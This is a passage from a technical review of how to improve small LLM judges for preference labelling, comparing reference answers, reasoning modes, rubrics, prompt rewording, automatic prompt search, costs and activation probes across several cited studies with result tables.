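The benefit was mostly on questions the judge couldn't answer. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o with its own reference scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the rest. With a human reference, it scored 0.86 and 0.80 respectively. This is a serious problem for preference labelling without references, because developers usually want to improve the policy on the questions that a small judge is most likely to get wrong.

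Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a person writes the reference. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. So a wrong reference is much worse than none, but a model-written reference may be good enough if it has been checked.

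The study probably overstates how much references help judges, because the analysts who marked the answers worked from the same references and were told to treat them as correct. Experts had repeatedly verified the finance references, so this shouldn't matter much for final answers. It may matter more for intermediate steps, which the analysts also had to compare with the reference.

A judge must also be capable enough to use a reference at all. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave three small Qwen3 models an answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet before each comparison in RewardBench. The models judged each pair in both orders, without reasoning first.

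| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, no reference | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, reference | 57.1% | 45.8% | 49.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, no reference | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reference | 91.6% | 49.6% | 67.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, no reference | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reference | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |

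Averaged over the four categories, the smallest model lost about one point, the middle one gained three and the largest gained six. Within this range, the reference answer widened the gap between judges. The smallest model was close to guessing on three of the categories and apparently couldn't make the comparison even when given a good answer.

### When there is no single right answer

Krumdick and colleagues deliberately left out MT-Bench's open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog about Hawaii. A travel blog can differ from the reference in every sentence and still be better, whereas an answer to a finance question is wrong if it doesn't give the one correct figure.

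When tone matters, as in a condolence letter, a reference shows only one acceptable answer, and a judge may reward whichever response resembles it more. Similarity is a poor guide even for checkable questions. When Krumdick and colleagues had programs pick the answer closest to the reference, the best program reached a kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the worst judge that had the human reference. Practical advice falls between these two cases. A reference that uses ice to remove candle wax would help a judge reject hot water, but might also lead it to reject another method that works. For such requests, a rubric item that states what every good answer must achieve seems safer than one complete answer.

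### What the extra text costs

Suppose a request and its two answers take 1,000 tokens, and each example is equally long. Five examples raise the input to 6,000 tokens. A small judge that costs a twentieth as much per token as the strong model then costs 30% as much as one call to the strong model without examples, or 60% if it judges the answers in both orders. Some services discount text that every call repeats, which makes a fixed set of examples cheaper but does little for examples selected separately for each request. Song and colleagues' prompts were about 70 times as long with 128 examples as with one, which would eliminate the small judge's price advantage.

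A reference answer is shorter than a set of worked examples. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, adding a reference raised the judge's computation to between 1.2 and 1.6 times the baseline, while adding seven examples raised it to between 7 and 10 times. The greater burden is writing the references. Each of the finance questions took about an hour to create, including its reference. Even at ten minutes per reference, a dataset as large as LLM-jp's, with more than 150,000 pairs, would take one person about 13 working years if every pair had its own request and so needed its own reference.

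A strong model can write the references instead, and today's models would make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. As with rubrics, this is worth doing only when the small judge compares several answers to the same request. If the reference ends in a number or a short phrase, a program can often check the answers against it without a judge.

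## Asking the judge to reason before it decides

Instead of giving the judge a reference answer, the developer can ask it to work out its own solution, or at least check both answers step by step, before it gives a verdict. Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so an explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Writing first also lets the judge note an intermediate result and use it in the next step, whereas a judge that replies with a single letter has to do all its checking while producing that letter.

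*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which reasoning first helped. The judge compared two solutions to a problem about how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, but 49 is 7 × 7 and counts twice, so the total is eight. Answer B missed the second 7 in 49. When the judge wrote only a short explanation, it preferred B because B's working was more detailed. In its reasoning mode, it calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and chose A.

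A weaker judge might not know that 49 counts twice. It would list the seven multiples, get seven, see that B agrees and choose B. The verdict would still be wrong despite the reasoning, but it would now come with a neat derivation. Long calculations are hard for small judges even when they know the method. A judge that gets each step right 95% of the time completes eight steps without a mistake 66% of the time, but at 80% per step that falls to 17%. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) reports that small judges that read images as well as text also struggled to spot errors in a chain of reasoning, even when the task looked simple.

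Reasoning can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. On a medical question, also from Zhang and colleagues, the judge with the short explanation chose the correct answer. The reasoning judge decided early that the question was mainly about sensing vibration, settled on a different option, and marked the correct answer down for not choosing that option.

A judge may also favour one side from the start and write reasons to support it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a remedy on judges that too readily called a claim supported or refuted when the evidence conflicted. Each judge first listed the evidence on both sides without giving a verdict, then decided in a separate call with that list in the prompt. Three of the four judges gave such verdicts less often, but most of the unjustified verdicts remained.

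### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

A developer can get a judge to reason in two ways. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which means adding an instruction such as "compare the answers step by step before giving your verdict" to the prompt. This works with any model that can follow the instruction. The other is to switch on the reasoning mode of a model already trained to write long reasoning before it answers. Qwen3 has a parameter for this, and GPT-5.4 has a reasoning-effort setting. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" to isolate the effects of prompts and repeated scores.

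Only the added sentence is prompt engineering in the strict sense, because a model learns to reason in a thinking mode through training. But the developer doesn't change the weights in either case, so the distinction matters mainly for predicting the size of the gain. Lee and colleagues gained about a point from prompted reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, prompted for a short explanation, with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The first was right 67.3% of the time and the second 79.9%. The extra training may have changed more than the reasoning, but a short explanation clearly didn't provide most of the benefit.

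### The main remedies on the same small judges

Jayarao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of reasoning with the other remedies. They used the same three Qwen3 models and RewardBench pairs as in their test of reference answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the benchmark's four categories, and the 4-billion-parameter model's computation relative to what it used with the plain prompt. Thinking was switched off for every row except the last.

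| Addition to the plain prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Computation (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 67.6% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three examples | 54.3% | 70.4% | 82.2% | 3.7 |
| Seven examples | 56.4% | 71.8% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 52.9% | 71.2% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 50.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Three verdicts combined | 53.8% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Thinking mode | 62.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

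Thinking improved the judges at every size, by 10.1, 10.3 and 10.6 points, so the gap between the smallest and largest judge stayed at about 27 points. With thinking, the 1.7-billion-parameter model came within about a point of the 4-billion-parameter model without it, a gain equal to roughly one step in size. The study included no large judge. It also has no results for thinking combined with a rubric or a reference answer, which would be the natural setup for a developer to try next.

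The gain depended heavily on the type of request. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 77.1% to 96.1% on RewardBench's reasoning category (mathematics and code) and from 60.1% to 78.8% on hard chat questions. It gained 3.5 points on safety and only one point on ordinary chat, where it already scored 95%. On a sample of the same benchmark in 23 languages, the average rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, again mostly because of mathematics, code and hard chat.

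Safety was the only category where a rubric clearly beat thinking, by 95.3% to 87.7% for the largest model and 84.5% to 71.7% for the middle one. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgements depend on specific policies, which a rubric can spell out. However, they wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and the safety rubrics reveal much of the answer by stating whether the judge should favour a refusal. A developer labelling mixed requests wouldn't know in advance which ones call for a refusal, so the rubrics' advantage would probably shrink.

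The smallest model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking on, which Jayarao and colleagues take as evidence that judging requires a minimum level of capability. Its verdicts were unreadable 7.0% of the time on hard chat and 4.3% of the time on safety. If the scores count these as errors, its readable verdicts were right almost exactly half the time, no better than chance.

### Which errors thinking removes

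Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes to the prompt altered the judge's verdicts. They used 1,000 pairs and ran the 4-billion-parameter model only with and without thinking, so there are no matching figures for examples, rubrics or reference answers. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
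| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming an answer's author as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Giving an answer's author a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about volunteering | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding the worse answer with repetition | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Together, the swap test and the accuracy figures show roughly which errors thinking removed. When a verdict changes with the order, the judge is right once and wrong once. With thinking off, 27% of verdicts on hard chat changed, which accounts for about 14 points of the judge's 40% error rate. The other 26 points came from pairs it got wrong in both orders. With thinking on, errors of this second kind fell to about 11 points.

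Thinking more than halved the errors that remain when the two responses switch order. These errors are mostly systematic. Repeated votes can't correct systematic errors, and combining three verdicts raised this judge's score by less than a point. On hard chat, thinking corrected the verdict on 22.5% of items and made a correct verdict wrong on 4.0%.

### What the extra tokens cost

By Jayarao and colleagues' measure, thinking needs less than a quarter of the computation that seven examples need. But their measure gives similar weight to reading and writing a token, and commercial services charge more for writing. Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Applying that six-to-one ratio to the Qwen3 figures raises the relative cost of thinking from 1.8 to about 3.4 and lowers the relative cost of seven examples from 8.2 to about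 4.8. A discount for repeated text could make the examples cheaper than thinking, though they would still be less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues counted only generated tokens. With reasoning on, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 generated 19 times as many, and its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4%. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters generated about six times as many, and their accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.5% and from 82.2% to 87.9%. These accuracy gains are smaller than Jayarao and colleagues', perhaps because the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study already wrote a short explanation with reasoning off.

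If a small judge's price per call is a twentieth of the strong model's, thinking raises the cost of one verdict to 17% of a strong-model verdict without thinking. Judging both orders raises it to 34%, and taking five votes in each order would raise it to 170%. A developer who added all these remedies to the small judge would therefore pay more than for one verdict from the strong model without thinking.

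Reasoning only on the pairs that need it would save money. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and code, and little or not at all on questions of safety and knowledge. They tried asking the judge whether it needed to reason, but Qwen3-4B answered yes for 99.5% of pairs. A small network they trained on labelled pairs was better at choosing when to reason. With the two Llama models, using this network gave 80.4% accuracy at 2.5 times the cost of never reasoning, while reasoning on every pair gave 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. Training a network goes beyond prompting, but a developer could get some of the saving by turning on reasoning only for mathematics and code.

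### How reasoning narrows the spread of scores

Having the judge reason in writing first can lose information when a program reads the judge's token probabilities. Suppose a judge scores two answers without reasoning. It gives X a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives Y a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1, so X wins. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking only the most likely score discards the judge's uncertainty. If the judge first writes that each answer is good with minor gaps, it may then put nearly all the probability on 7 for both, which makes the averages almost equal.

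Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect in GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared asking for a brief explanation before the verdict with asking for the verdict alone. When Llama-3.1-8B scored each RewardBench answer separately, the explanation cut the average standard deviation of its scores from 0.101 to 0.060, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's fell from 0.103 to 0.039.

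For Llama, the narrower spread came with lower accuracy. Measured by its average scores, it was right 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Measured by only its most likely score, it was right 72.2% of the time without an explanation and 69.6% with one. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons based on average scores.

When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring them, the small models were more accurate with the explanation. Llama's accuracy was 74.2% with it and 68.6% without it, while GPT-4o did slightly better without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers at once is harder for a small judge, so the help from reasoning outweighs the lost information. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports a similar split on hard pairs. Without an explanation, weaker judges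 often became much less consistent, while a few of the best models stayed about as consistent or improved slightly.

Llama's best result on RewardBench therefore came from scoring each answer separately, without reasoning, and averaging the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities. This is also one of the cheapest methods if the service returns those probabilities. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat the most likely score.

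A brief explanation from Llama is very different from the long reasoning of a model trained to produce it, so these results are consistent with the gains from thinking modes. On mathematics and code, the explanation lowered Llama's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored answers separately, whereas thinking raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 19 points. Writing a few sentences of explanation may commit the judge to a view that it hasn't tested by doing the calculation.

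### How much reasoning is enough

The amount of reasoning varies widely between models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models on moral questions and found that thinking mode used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call in Claude and 2,639 in Qwen3.5.

Extra reasoning seems to help weak judges more than strong ones. In *OSReward*, stronger thinking settings added a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 84% when its reasoning roughly quadrupled, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

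Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low and medium reasoning effort in all ten of their models. The effort level changed accuracy by only 0.1 points on average and switched about 2% of verdicts. But the judges had the correct answer in the prompt, and the labels for most items came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, so the test could hardly have shown a large benefit.

Laddha and colleagues tested smaller judges, also with an answer key, and compared verdicts of at most ten tokens with replies of up to 8,192 tokens. The longer replies raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 43.2% to 65.5% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 77.5% to 86.6%, but lowered Phi-4's from 89.6% to 87.2%. On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges they tested both ways were more accurate with the short verdicts. The answer key probably explains why this seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding.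 With the key in the prompt, the judge only has to compare two results, and reworking the problem gives it more chances to make a mistake.

Their tests of open-ended scoring had mixed results. Phi-4-Reasoning's scores for conversations had a correlation of 0.57 with those of two large models, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. On summaries, the correlation with human experts' scores was 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning and 0.52 for the ordinary version. Laddha and colleagues recommend reasoning models for open-ended scoring, although the large gain was in agreement with other models rather than with people.

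Longer reasoning also made some judges more sensitive to their instructions. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points with ten-token verdicts and by 11.9 points with longer reasoning, apparently because it began finding fault with correct answers.

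## Sensitivity to wording and automatic prompt search

Adding criteria, examples or reasoning changes what a prompt asks the judge to do, but a developer can also change only the phrasing, for instance by replacing "Which response is better?" with "Pick the stronger response". If the new phrasing alters some verdicts, the two prompts can differ in accuracy on a test set for reasons that won't carry over to new pairs. When a developer tries many prompts and keeps the best one, its score therefore reflects some luck as well as any real improvement. However, searching for a better phrasing can only help if phrasing affects the verdicts.

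The more often two prompt wordings give the same verdict, the less accuracy can improve by switching between them, whether through a better prompt or luck. If they agree on 91% of pairs, their accuracies can differ by at most 9 points, and by that much only if all the changed verdicts correct mistakes or all introduce them. If half the changes correct a mistake and half introduce one, accuracy stays the same.

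### How often rewording changes the verdict

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured wording consistency for 25 judges on 880 items. Three tasks had 250 items each: deciding whether a statement was true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and choosing the passage more relevant to a query. The other 130 were MT-Bench preference pairs on which human voters had a clear favourite. Each item came with two of five short instructions for its task, and each judge received each instruction twice, which measured repeat consistency. All but one judge ran at temperature zero. The difference between repeat consistency and wording consistency gave the agreement lost to rewording alone.

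The average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for truth, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which has more ratings a judge can switch between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. The 18.1-point figure also overstates the risk for preference labels built from scores, because a rewording that raises both answers' scores by a point doesn't change which answer wins.

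Bellibatlu and colleagues chose 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. The average loss for preference was clearly above zero, but after a correction for testing four tasks, the evidence that it exceeded 2 points fell just short of statistical significance. The analysis treated each company's models as a cluster because they share training data and methods, and seven of the 25 judges came from Alibaba. This clustering made the average less certain.

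The average also hides large differences between judges. The table shows results for eight judges on the preference pairs. The loss in the fourth column uses only one of the two answer orders, so it differs slightly from the gap between the second and third columns.

| Judge | Same verdict, same wording | Same verdict, new wording | Loss from rewording | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
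| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 76.9% | 6.5 points | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.2% | 86.9% | 5.0 points | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.6% | 95.4% | 2.7 points | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 91.1% | 5.8 points | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 96.5% | 1.5 points | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93.8% | 84.6% | 13.1 points | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.5% | 89.6% | 8.1 points | 3.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.4 points | 0.0% |

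Llama-3.1-8B almost always repeats its verdict when the prompt is unchanged, but rewording the instruction changes about 9% of its verdicts. A developer who checked only repeat consistency would think the model was stable. Qwen3-8B is inconsistent on 17% of pairs even when the wording stays the same. Formatting probably explains most of this, since 11.2% of its replies were unreadable and each unreadable reply counts as a disagreement. Restricting the output to a valid letter, or reading the verdict from token probabilities, might make Qwen3-8B much more consistent without changing the instruction.

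Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size did not predict stability within the Qwen3 family. On relevance, for example, the loss was 3.2 points with 8 billion parameters, 0.4 with 14 billion and 3.6 with 32 billion. However, wording consistency before the subtraction rises with size on all four tasks, going from 77% to 87% to 95% on preference. The larger models improved mostly by repeating their own answers more reliably and following the format. A developer who asks each question once benefits from these improvements just as much as from lower sensitivity to wording.

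### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive

Suppose that on one pair a judge picks answer X with probability p under one wording and q under another. Two calls with the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two calls with the second agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Two calls with different wordings agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average of the first two gives

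loss from rewording = (p − q)²

If rewording moves a steady judge's probability of choosing an answer from 0.95 to 0.05, the loss is 0.81. If it moves a noisy judge's probability from 0.7 to 0.3, the loss is only 0.16, even though the usual verdict reverses in both cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore require a repeat consistency of at least 0.90, which Qwen3-8B does not reach on the preference pairs.

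They also give a real example, in which they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Its loss on the preference pairs fell from 8.1 points to 1.2. The judge looked less sensitive to wording, even though its wording consistency had dropped from 89.6% to 86.9%, because its repeat consistency had dropped further, from 96.5% to 88.1%.

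The benchmark probably understates sensitivity to wording for close pairs, because its preference items all had a clear human majority, whereas two answers from the same policy are often nearly equal. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that in Yagubyan's study, where the pairs were much closer in quality, rewording changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. However, nobody independently checked that the benchmark's paired instructions mean the same thing, so some changes in verdict may reflect a real difference in the question.

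### Prompts that suit some judges better than others

*PRIMEAPE* compares twelve judges under three prompts that differ in more than phrasing. One gives the judge the role of an expert evaluator and asks for numbered verdicts, another briefly defines each criterion, and the third turns the criteria into questions. Across seven languages and five criteria, the same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

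That figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because first place can change when the best judges are nearly tied. Most languages had 200 comparisons or fewer, and each judge answered only once, so some of the changes are random. The overall rankings under different prompts still had a Spearman correlation of 0.74.

Small judges varied far more than the best large ones. The table shows the English results as macro-F1, a score out of 100 that equally weights how well a judge identifies wins for A, wins for B and ties. The share of readable verdicts is in brackets.

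| Judge | Expert role | Brief definitions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 38.4 (99%) | 17.5 (52%) | 29.9 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 (99%) | 12.0 (31%) | 9.3 (21%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.2 (85%) | 20.2 (69%) | 24.4 (98%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6 (100%) | 24.1 (100%) | 24.7 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 (100%) | 42.5 (100%) | 40.5 (100%) |

The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini came second of the twelve judges with the expert-role prompt, less than two points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but eleventh with the brief definitions, 25 points behind. Formatting explains much but not all of the drop, since Phi-4-mini also lost 8.5 points under the third prompt, where nearly every verdict was readable.

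The benchmark's main English results use the brief definitions because that prompt scored best most often across judges and criteria, counting only readable verdicts. These results therefore greatly understate how well Phi-4-mini can judge. A fair comparison between a small judge and a large one needs a prompt chosen for each. But Phi-4-mini's best result may be partly luck. In French, the expert-role prompt left it almost 11 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

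Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models with five types of prompt. Two were plain instructions, one to give the verdict first and the other to give the explanation first. The third added detailed rules, and the fourth added two worked examples to those rules. In the fifth, the judge had to write its own answer and compare it with the one under review. Each of the 534 items required a yes-or-no verdict, usually on whether an answer was harmful or otherwise undesirable. Biskupski and Kleber dropped the weaker models and prompts in stages, leaving twelve models and three prompts.

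Models with at least 32 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, generally did best with the most complex of the remaining prompts, the one with rules and examples. Most smaller models did better with the rules alone or the plain instruction, and neither was consistently ahead. The complex prompt also led to formatting failures. On one set of items, models with up to 32 billion parameters followed the requested format only 74 to 85% of the time.

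Asking a model to review its own verdict in a second call made nearly every combination worse, with the largest drops for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One person labelled all the items, and none involved choosing between two answers, so the size threshold may not apply to preference judging. Still, the study gives a reason to try simple prompts on a small judge before elaborate ones.

### How automatic search works

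A program can do this trial and error. Most versions follow the same loop:

1. Start with an instruction and have a language model propose variations.
2. Run the judge with each variation on a sample of pairs.
3. Score each variation, either by its accuracy on labelled pairs or by some measure that needs no labels.
4. Keep the best one and repeat from there.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, introduced a label-free version named ZEPO. GPT-3.5 wrote five paraphrases of the current instruction in each of five rounds. The program then picked the one with the highest fairness, which for a choice between A and B is

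fairness = −| 0.5 − share of pairs on which the judge picks A |

If the pairs are in random order, a good judge should pick A about half the time, which gives a fairness of 0. The starting instruction for comparing the fluency of summaries scored −0.417, so the judge picked the same letter on about 92% of pairs. The best paraphrase scored −0.018, which lowered that share to about 52%.

Fairness alone doesn't make a judge good. A judge that picks at random or always prefers the longer answer would have a fairness of 0. Zhou and colleagues chose this measure because, among paraphrases of the same instruction, those that produced more balanced verdicts also agreed better with people. This correlation is plausible when the paraphrases differ mainly in how much position bias they produce.

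On two sets of summaries, ZEPO raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama-3 8B. Swapping the order of the answers also removes much of the position bias, and it worked better than ZEPO. The next table shows the average correlations for Llama-3 8B on one of the sets.

| Instruction | One order | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
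| Original | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Found by ZEPO | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Once the developer averages both orders, the search adds only 0.03, and most of that comes from one of the four qualities the judge compared. But the search costs less because it runs only once, while averaging both orders doubles the number of calls for every label. On this set, testing 25 paraphrases on 840 comparisons each took 21,000 calls to the small judge. If each call costs a twentieth as much as a call to the strong model, the search costs as much as about 1,050 strong-model verdicts, which is little for a dataset of 150,000 pairs.

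In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used labels to choose prompts for judging pairs of short stories from Reddit. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one. They wrote the candidate prompts by hand (six according to the appendix, five according to the main text). Some listed literary criteria such as imagery and tension, and others asked which story Reddit users would upvote. For each model family, they tested the prompts with one mid-range model on 500 pairs and kept the most accurate prompt.

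All the reported accuracies for prompted judges use these selected prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.1%, GPT-4.1 70.2%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.0%, Qwen2.5-7B 59.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Even with a prompt chosen for each family, the smallest judges scored 13 to 15 points below the best one. There are no matching figures for a single untuned prompt, so the benefit of the selection is unknown. A prompt chosen with a mid-range model may also not be the best one for the smallest model in its family.

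Fein and colleagues also tried automatic tools such as TextGrad, which uses written feedback from a language model to revise a prompt, and got worse prompts than their own. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence against such tools. Automated rule-rewriting did help in a 2026 test by Liao and colleagues, but the judges had 30 billion parameters or more, and it improved their consistency rather than their accuracy.

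### Whether a prompt carries over to another model

Small models are replaced often, so developers would like to reuse a good prompt. In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good prompt can be reused across models, both for answering factual questions and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One question set covered 41 types of fact, with ten phrasings of the question for each type. Nine open models shared GPT-3.5's best phrasing for 61 to 88% of the types, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

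They then had LLaMA-2-7B choose phrasings for GPT-3.5 using 100 examples and tested those phrasings on other examples. The last column shows how much the small model's choice improved on an average phrasing, as a share of the possible improvement.

| Task for GPT-3.5 | Average phrasing | Chosen by LLaMA-2-7B | Chosen by GPT-3.5 | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths | 17.1% | 26.1% | 27.8% | 84% |
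| 41 types of fact | 61.9% | 67.6% | 71.3% | 61% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 57.0% | 58.7% | 64.0% | 25% |

The choice carried over least on the last task, which is the closest to judging because the model compares two texts and gives a verdict. Cheng and colleagues also moved prompts from a small model to a large one, whereas a developer who has refined a prompt on a strong judge needs to move it to a smaller model.

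Studies of judges give less support for reusing a prompt across models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Norwegian was the only language where the prompt chosen for it suited more than half of the judges. Biskupski and Kleber found that worked examples helped large models more than small ones, so a prompt refined on a strong judge could be too complex for a small one. Since a small judge takes little compute to run, searching again on that judge is probably safer than reusing another model's prompt.

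### Whether the gain holds on fresh pairs

A prompt search can seem to find a better prompt even when all the candidates are equally accurate. Suppose ten phrasings are equally accurate, any two give different verdicts on 10% of pairs, and the developer scores them all on the same 200 labelled pairs. On average, the highest-scoring phrasing will beat the group's mean by about 2.4 points by luck. With a hundred phrasings, the gap is about 4 points. General criteria added one to three points in the experiments by Lee, Lail, Cao and their colleagues, so a modest search could appear to match that gain without improving the judge.

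If the phrasings do differ in accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real:

real share of the lead = s² / (s² + d / 2n)

If the true accuracies of ten phrasings have a standard deviation of one point, and any two phrasings disagree on 10% of pairs, the phrasing that scores best on 200 labelled pairs beats the average of the ten by about 2.9 points, but only 0.8 of that remains on new pairs. With 2,000 labelled pairs, the apparent lead is smaller, at 1.7 points, but 1.4 of it remains, so the larger sample selects a better prompt.

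A developer can detect this kind of luck by scoring the winning prompt once on pairs not used in the search, if there are enough pairs to detect a gain of a point or two. Fein and colleagues did this by choosing prompts on pairs from their training data and reporting accuracy on a separate test set. *PRIMEAPE* chose its prompts on the same comparisons it used to score the judges, which favours the selected prompts. A gain can disappear on new items, as with Lail's weighted blend of two judges, which scored three points lower on held-out items than on the items used to tune it.

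Testing a prompt on held-out pairs from the same source won't expose every false gain. In Fein and colleagues' data, the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of pairs before they removed some pairs to balance the lengths. People chose the longer answer about 70% of the time in the MT-Bench votes used by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who also balanced their preference pairs. A search on unbalanced pairs could pick a prompt that makes the judge favour longer answers. The gain would hold on held-out pairs with the same imbalance but disappear on pairs from a policy whose longer answers are no better. To catch this, the developer needs some human labels on the policy's own answers, including plenty of pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

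## Internal signals and further training compared with prompting

Suppose a small judge wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether the hot-water answer "takes off the hard wax before using any heat". It may have failed to follow the order of the steps, or its internal activations may reflect the right order and it answered "yes" anyway, as it does to most questions of this kind. A better prompt could well fix that bias towards "yes", but a failure to follow the steps calls for more reasoning, a reference answer or a different model.

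Researchers can look for unexpressed ability with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts the verdict. If the probe is right much more often than the model's written answers, the activations contain useful information missing from those answers. But most probes need training labels, and a probe can learn from them to make distinctions that the model itself doesn't compute.

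### Three readouts from one model

Xie and colleagues compared three readouts on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge decided whether one answer met one rubric criterion. The general dataset, PointRubric, has 1,042 requests with four answers each. The science dataset has 1,500 questions, each with a reference answer and an answer from Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o supplied all the trusted labels. A human annotator checked a sample of 100 PointRubric answers and agreed with 90.9% of GPT-4o's labels, weighted by the importance of the criteria.

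For the generated verdict, the prompt tells the judge to write 1 or 0 with no explanation, and a program parses the reply. For the Yes/No readout, the program takes the probabilities of the two words before the model writes anything:

Δ = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

probability that the criterion is met = σ(Δ)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.3, Δ is 0.69 and the result is 0.67. A result of 0.5 or higher counts as met.

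For the probe, the program runs the model on a similar prompt and copies its activations at the last token of one layer, a long list of numbers h. A linear classifier turns them into a probability:

probability that the criterion is met = σ(w·h + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to match GPT-4o's labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Xie and colleagues chose the layer and the cutoff for "met" using a separate set of labelled questions.

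| Judge | General set: generated | General set: Yes/No | General set: probe | Science: generated | Science: Yes/No | Science: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
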